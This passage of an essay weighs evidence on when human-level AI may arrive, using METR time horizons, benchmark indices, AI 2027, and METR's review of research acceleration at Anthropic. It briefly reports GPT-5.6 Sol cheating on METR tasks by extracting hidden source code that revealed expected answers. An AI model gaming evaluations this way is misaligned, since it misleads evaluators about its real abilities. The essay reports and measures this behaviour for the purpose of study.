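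We can learn more from what the speaker offers to give up. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noticed that it didn't promise that Meta would slow down or stop. Amodei and Altman have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which means giving up some secrecy and convenience. If one of them stopped training new models while his rivals carried on, that would be much stronger evidence that he believed his own warnings.

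Critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build AI on different principles, so he stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. Marcus has made his name by criticising them, in books and a newsletter, and would find it awkward to say he had been wrong. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. This removed an obvious conflict of interest, but his public reputation now also depends on a particular view.

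Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because they make even agreement among its members suspect. Scientists who compete with other fields for money may get into the habit of overstating their results. AI researchers gain if governments and universities believe that AI is about to matter enormously, and this should make the dates they give in surveys too early. But their recent mistakes about when AI would manage particular tasks have mostly been dates that were too late.

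### Would they bet on it?

A forecaster who stakes money on a date has something to lose by exaggerating. In their 2002 bet on the Turing test, Kapor and Kurzweil each staked $10,000, with the winnings to go to charity. But equal stakes reveal little about confidence, because Kurzweil only had to think success slightly more likely than failure, and Kapor slightly less likely. The sum was also small for two wealthy men, and the bet brought them a lot of publicity.

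The bet was more useful for its rules, because both sides had to agree on what would count. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people chatting with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the machine for the human 73% of the time. That result didn't settle the bet, because those conversations lasted five minutes and the bet's judges will have two hours with each candidate. A win for Kurzweil wouldn't show that human-level AI had arrived either, since a machine could talk like a person and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

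A bet with unequal stakes can reveal more about someone's confidence than an even bet. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even on average if her chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). So an enthusiast willing to risk $9,000 to win $1,000 that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2029 would have to be at least 90% sure of it, or not care about the money. A doubter who says there is no chance of it should be happy to risk even more than $9,000 to win $1,000 by betting against it.

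Bets about human-level AI are hard to arrange because someone who expects it to make everybody rich, or kill them, has little use for money that arrives afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem in a bet about the end of the world by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But these are also the terms of a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a borrower might accept without believing anything about AI.

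People also reveal what they believe by how they live. Zvi headed a discussion of very short timelines with the remark "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." The same post mentions that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. That pledge is much more expensive than Kurzweil's $10,000. It is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but not that he is right, just as Yudkowsky's sincerity in 1999 was not evidence for his early dates.

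## What do measured trends in AI ability show?

In 2005, forecasters could chart the price of computing, but nobody had a chart of what AI could do with it. There are now several, and the best known is METR's, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. Most people have a better idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon than of how hard it is to score 80% on a particular test.

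### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions, and a program can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and times their successful attempts. It combines the times with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

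An AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. AI usually succeeds more often at short tasks than at long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, the curve has the form

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup> equals one quarter, since 1/(1 + ¼) is 80%.

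The 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, Mythos Preview would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. Four minutes is therefore only a rough estimate, but it does show that a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can't be trusted to finish 16-hour tasks.

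A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance at every task of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

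These are some of the main results:

| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
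| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. METR corrected a modelling error that March, so its current figures differ slightly. Changing the tasks had a larger effect, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cutting that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on the new tasks, and every 109 days on the old ones. Since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days.

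Even the enlarged collection has few tasks hard enough for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because when a model solves nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. After Opus 4.6 seemed to double the previous record in two months, METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

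Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which it cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task collection includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

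### Extending the line

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so a system with a 16-hour horizon needs seven doublings to reach a horizon of one work-year (2<sup>7</sup> is 128). The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | 20 months | November 2027 |
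| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 196 days | 45 months | December 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 4 months | 37 months | April 2029 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 20 months | May 2028 |

All five dates are less than five years away. An error in the starting point would shift them less than a slowdown in growth would. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 32 months starting from 8.5 hours, the low end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval, or about 21 months starting from 55 hours, the high end. If it doubled every four months for a year and then every 196 days, it would reach 2,000 hours in about May 2029.

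The trend also came close to predicting the time horizon of Astra, which OpenAI released in September. At one doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon in March would have grown to 45 hours by then, and METR's estimate for Astra is about a working week. This supports the trend, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and the 16 hours was only a lower bound.

Errors in the human times may not affect the trend. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and that its sample was biased. But if every time were double the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would stay the same. The forecast would be off by one doubling time, or about four months. Errors that grew with the length of the task would be worse, and they are hard to rule out because METR has timed people on so few long tasks.

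### Would a work-year horizon be human-level AI?

A work-year horizon on METR's tasks would not by itself make an AI human-level, because a human-level AI has to do most kinds of mental work. METR gives several reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do every job. Its tasks cover only a few technical fields. The people it times are new to each project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Success rates fell substantially when METR had people judge AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

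A 50% chance of success isn't enough for many jobs either. Even a worker with an 80% chance of completing each step will complete ten steps in a row only 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>) if they can't correct mistakes.

Human-level AI might not need a work-year horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much paid work consists of short, separate tasks. An insurance clerk, for example, may spend a year on claims that take twenty minutes each, so an AI with a one-hour horizon could do the job if it were reliable enough and knew the firm's rules. A work-year horizon is still a useful milestone, because AI would probably have to plan and recover from mistakes to reach it, but it is not a definition of human-level AI.

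Moravec extrapolated the speed of computers and had to guess what they would be able to do. METR measures what AI can do, which is a great improvement, but a forecaster still has to show that the trend applies to work outside METR's set of tasks.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research, and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. One of the models behind these dates calculated how long the trend would take to get from the current time horizon to the one that a superhuman programmer was assumed to need.

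The forecasters thought that the doubling time might shrink. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at an hour or at a thousandth of a second. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central point of a long critique. He argued that this assumption largely determined the model's dates, even though they seemed to come from METR's data. He also showed that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and found mistakes in the project's code.

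Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, agreed with some of these criticisms and corrected the mistakes. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must steepen before then. This is a good reason to allow for acceleration, but it doesn't show when acceleration will begin or that each doubling will be 10% shorter than the last. METR's data are also inconclusive. The doubling time has fallen since 2019, but the latest figure of 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The project later replaced the model with a more detailed one that gave later dates.

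People could check the scenario's forecasts within months. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replied that the scenario's accelerating curve put the figure at four hours by the end of the year, and didn't expect any model to get there in time. None did, but Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours the following March, so the missed date didn't mean that progress had stalled.

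In early 2026 the authors graded their own predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and that most of their other predictions were roughly on schedule. At that speed, the scenario's superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. Others might have graded the predictions more strictly, but the authors had published enough numbers for anyone to redo the grading, which is more than most forecasters have done. By November 2026, Kokotajlo was saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen "in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)).

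### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other trend forecasters often use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, choosing the values that best explain all the results. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks, and add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

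In the models METR has tested, five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year is therefore 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own figure, so the trend is probably not specific to METR's tasks. But both measures have the weakness of relying on tests with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures, found it mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general. Mother Jones describes a similar limit to METR's November report on Anthropic, which measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests.

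Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 140 to 145 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 155. METR's results form an exponential curve if we plot hours and a straight line if we plot doublings, and neither plot shows whether AI ability itself is improving exponentially. The choice of scale affects which line looks natural to extend, but not when a time horizon actually passes 2,000 hours.

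### Naam's nine minutes

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who told him that extending METR's trend and others like it "suggests very short timelines". Hanania answered with a chart by the writer Ramez Naam. In November 2026, Naam argued more fully in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that those trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He used data released by OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents succeed at tasks the companies' own staff give them. He estimated that the agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible instructions.

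When Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons, the results were 41 times as long as Google's real figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so the gap was widening.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI estimates how long tasks would take its own people, who already know the work. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold.

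If AI improved as fast at real work as it does at METR's tasks, even a 33-fold gap would delay the trend by only about 20 months, which is roughly five doublings at four months each. That delay matters, but it is far shorter than the 22 years between 2028 and 2050. Naam knows this, so his argument depends mainly on his claim that AI is improving more slowly at real work.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) give some support to both Naam and his opponents. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's kind of curve to those figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is nearly as fast as METR's trend. But the 80% horizon grows only from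 about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take about a year and a half to double. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the fit suggests that the agents still fail at a persistent share of short tasks even as they succeed much more often at long ones.

Which horizon matters more depends on what the agents are for. A researcher who can quickly tell when an agent has failed loses little by letting it try, so even a 50% chance of success may save her a lot of time. A company that wants to replace her needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, or at least needs a way to tell when it has failed.

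The tasks may also have become harder. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff used to do the difficult four-hour jobs themselves and now hand them over, the success rate will understate the improvement. It could also overstate the improvement, if staff have learned what agents are good at and give them nothing else. The kind of task matters, since agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of those writing code to run finished models. The same article reports that by OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, faster than Epoch AI's 14, so test scores show no sign of having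 slowed down along with Naam's 80% horizon.

Naam has shown that nobody should read "a working week" on METR's chart as a week of an employee's work. But four months of data from one company is too short a record for him or his critics to show whether real work will keep falling further behind. OpenAI and Google could settle much of this by giving each new model the same set of real tasks and timing employees who already know the projects on a sample of those tasks.

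### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 seem at first like the best evidence that AI ability is general. The benchmark puts an AI into a simple game it has never seen, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve essentially all of the games. When ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 99.9%.

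ARC Prize also measured Astra at 62.7%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the model was the same in both tests. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which treats every company's models alike, Astra lost its private reasoning after each move. The higher score came from a set-up that let it keep that reasoning for the next move.

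The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. But the 99.9% score seems more relevant to whether a machine can do what people do in these games, because human players can remember their last idea. The higher score also shows that the ability depends on both the model and the software around it, so a forecaster who tracks only models could miss a large improvement from giving one of them a better memory.

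Neither score measures how well Astra would do outside the games. ARC Prize says the result doesn't prove AGI, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Astra's scores on other tests support this caution. It got 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Those scores are lower than we would have expected from the games alone, where Astra usually needed fewer moves than a typical person.

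### What the Riemann proof shows

Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the first question was whether they had. He released the proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, and at about 17 million lines it was far too long for anybody to read.

A proof can pass Lean's checks but prove a slightly different statement, depend on an assumption hidden in the files, or exploit a bug in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, looked for all three problems. By 21 November they had compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original Riemann hypothesis, and found no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written programs also checked the reasoning. Michael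 Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug.

The proof is therefore about as secure as a computer can make it, but mathematicians have yet to accept it in the usual way. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Its rules include publication and a wait of at least two years. Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole argument yet. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, which should make it easier to understand.

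It is harder to say how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue and Claude developed the arguments, so Claude did not produce the proof unguided. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), written before the proof had passed its checks, quotes him saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and reports that he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics. By his account, Claude did more than carry out calculations for him.

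The result surprised experts. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. Such misses are good evidence that AI is improving at mathematics faster than experts expect. However, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately shared a 900-page draft proof months earlier, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, a person could already solve the problem without AI, and Claude's success is slightly weaker evidence of how far AI has surpassed people.

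Mathematics is also unusual because Lean can check a machine's argument quickly and without a human judge. This let Claude and Alpöge rely on a proof that neither could have checked by reading. No program can check whether wedding guests are seated well. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### From checkable work to messy work

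AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. This works best when a program can mark attempts, as in coding and mathematics. Training this way is much harder when success takes years to recognise or when experts disagree about it. So the rapid growth in METR's time horizons might reflect progress in AI generally, or only in the abilities that companies can train most easily.

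METR's November report includes some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who had questioned estimates of extinction risk, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

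Being able to check the answer may not be enough, either. In an earlier experiment, METR asked six models to shorten the time needed to train a small language model, an open-ended research problem with a clear score. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000. METR roughly estimates that human researchers would achieve an improvement of about 4% with that budget. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but found many of them unoriginal. The difficulty was finding a good idea, since anyone could measure whether an idea had worked. These models came before Astra, so newer ones may do better.

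There is some evidence that AI is also improving at messy work, though from a lower level. When METR measured time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for software but growing equally fast. Closing that gap would take about ten doublings, or 40 months at four months each, so if software reached a work-year horizon in July 2028, this work would reach it in November 2031. If growth rates are equal, then, even a very large gap would delay human-level AI by only a few years.

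The assumption is hard to test, because METR's measurements in other fields also need tasks that somebody can score. Most mental work includes parts that are easy to check, such as whether a lawyer's brief cites real cases or a budget adds up. If AI gets very good at those parts, people can concentrate on the rest, and companies may find ways to train models on the judgements people make. A sceptic can answer that the rest is what clients pay for. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a rate of improvement.

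To measure a rate of improvement, METR would have to repeat its judgement tasks with each new generation of models, using the same judges and standards. If its staff found three useful tests out of ten next year and six the year after, forecasters could begin to extrapolate from that trend too. So far METR has reported only one result for tests designed by AI, which is zero, and that result is equally consistent with the skill appearing soon and with it being decades away.

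## What does evidence from inside the laboratories show?

Outsiders can test only the models that AI companies release, and a company may already be using a better one to build the next. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build better successors, which then do the same with little or no human work. If that happens, progress could soon outpace every public trend. This possibility is the main reason some forecasters think human-level AI could be a year or two away, even though AI still does badly at work that needs judgement. To find out whether the process has begun, we need to know what is happening inside a few companies, and until November 2026 nearly all the evidence came from the companies themselves.

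### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR test scores for unreleased models and data on computing, headcount and AI use, and METR interviewed about fifteen staff. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

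METR relied on Anthropic for help with the research as well as for access. In a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on the work, and that the company withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. But METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes its conclusion more believable. The team thought a company could double its pace only if something else had grown remarkably, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing.

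The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

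The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for all the ways of analysing them. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and members of its team disagreed.

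The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Other developers may instead have tuned their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case 1.9 is the better guide. OpenAI's figures give some reason to prefer the first explanation. On its own version of the index, its models have improved barely faster than the public trend, even though its researchers also use AI heavily. But the two companies' scales may differ, and OpenAI's may not include its best unreleased models.

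A single jump in scores can also make a trend line look steeper. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that came before them, and larger models usually score higher. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the scores quite well. That growth is still considerably faster than before, but less than twice as fast, and the jump might not happen again.

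The case for a lasting acceleration, rather than a single jump, comes mainly from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi thinks these models rule out the view that Mythos was a step up and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, though he accepts that the public models alone could support it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. But dprkay noticed that two of the internal results have the same dates as public models, and took them to come from different versions of the same underlying models. If so, very few independent results support a lasting acceleration, and all of them come from models that nobody outside the company can test.

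### Is AI causing the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

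If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. At the same 80% share, the multiplier would be 1.24 if the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, and 2.6 if it has tripled. METR's estimate allows for both the low figure, which would mean that AI is a useful research tool, and the high one, which would mean that it contributes more to progress than everything else combined.

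Anthropic's employees make much larger claims. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was twice the figure from a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it thought that people had put little effort into their answers and that one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it had already objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

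People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. The programmers thought it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). AI is much better now, so that slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

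METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and could not get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so results from the remaining volunteers would understate its usefulness. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

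Even if the employees are right about their own work, we can't infer from their answers how fast the company is progressing. Research requires computing for experiments as well as labour, and writing an experiment's code faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to *L<sup>a</sup>*, where *L* is the amount of effective labour and *a* is below 1. If *a* is one half, a twelvefold gain in labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If *a* is one quarter, it makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, which happens to match METR's measurement. Without knowing *a*, we can't use the polls to check METR's estimate.

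Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure in several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed that a line of code is as good as it used to be and that AI does not use more lines to do the same job. AI-written code can be longer than necessary, which could make his estimate too high, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

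### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A forecaster could extend the two figures in different ways. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass half in February 2027 and approach 100% a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by the same factor in each period, it will reach about 92% by February 2027. Neither calculation allows for the remaining work being the hardest to hand over. An AI that can lead a project under supervision may also still need the supervisor.

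According to OpenAI's November report, the median researcher's use of its AI agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, 62% more than in September. For the tenth who used them most, it was at least $23,000 a day. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that the company lets them use as much as they like, but not how much the agents improve the research.

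OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The question was hypothetical, and the answer may be too low if people dislike the idea of losing colleagues. The two companies also use different models. But a sevenfold difference is probably due in part to how the companies asked the question, which is a good reason not to base a forecast on either answer.

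OpenAI says people remain a core part of its research, and its agents succeed at only 35% of jobs that involve launching a training run. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an outside study published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, tested how AI does when it works alone. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A further attempt at one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are very few, the models are already out of date, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their own question. Still, the result fits what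 METR heard at Anthropic. AI can do much of the work of research without being able to produce research that specialists accept.

This makes a doubled pace of research limited evidence about how close human-level AI is. An AI that makes human researchers twice as fast could remain an assistant for years if it doesn't learn to choose the right problem. It could also learn to do so quite suddenly, and the companies would then no longer need to wait for people.

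### Evidence the public can't check

In return for access, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from its report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He also said that many of METR's conclusions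 matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

His argument is a good one for keeping training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding figures that would show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. We can't tell how many of the redactions covered such figures, and METR says it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

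Some of the evidence is unpublished, and METR admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more, so it is not confident about this. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so anyone who expects the acceleration to continue has to take this part of the case on trust.

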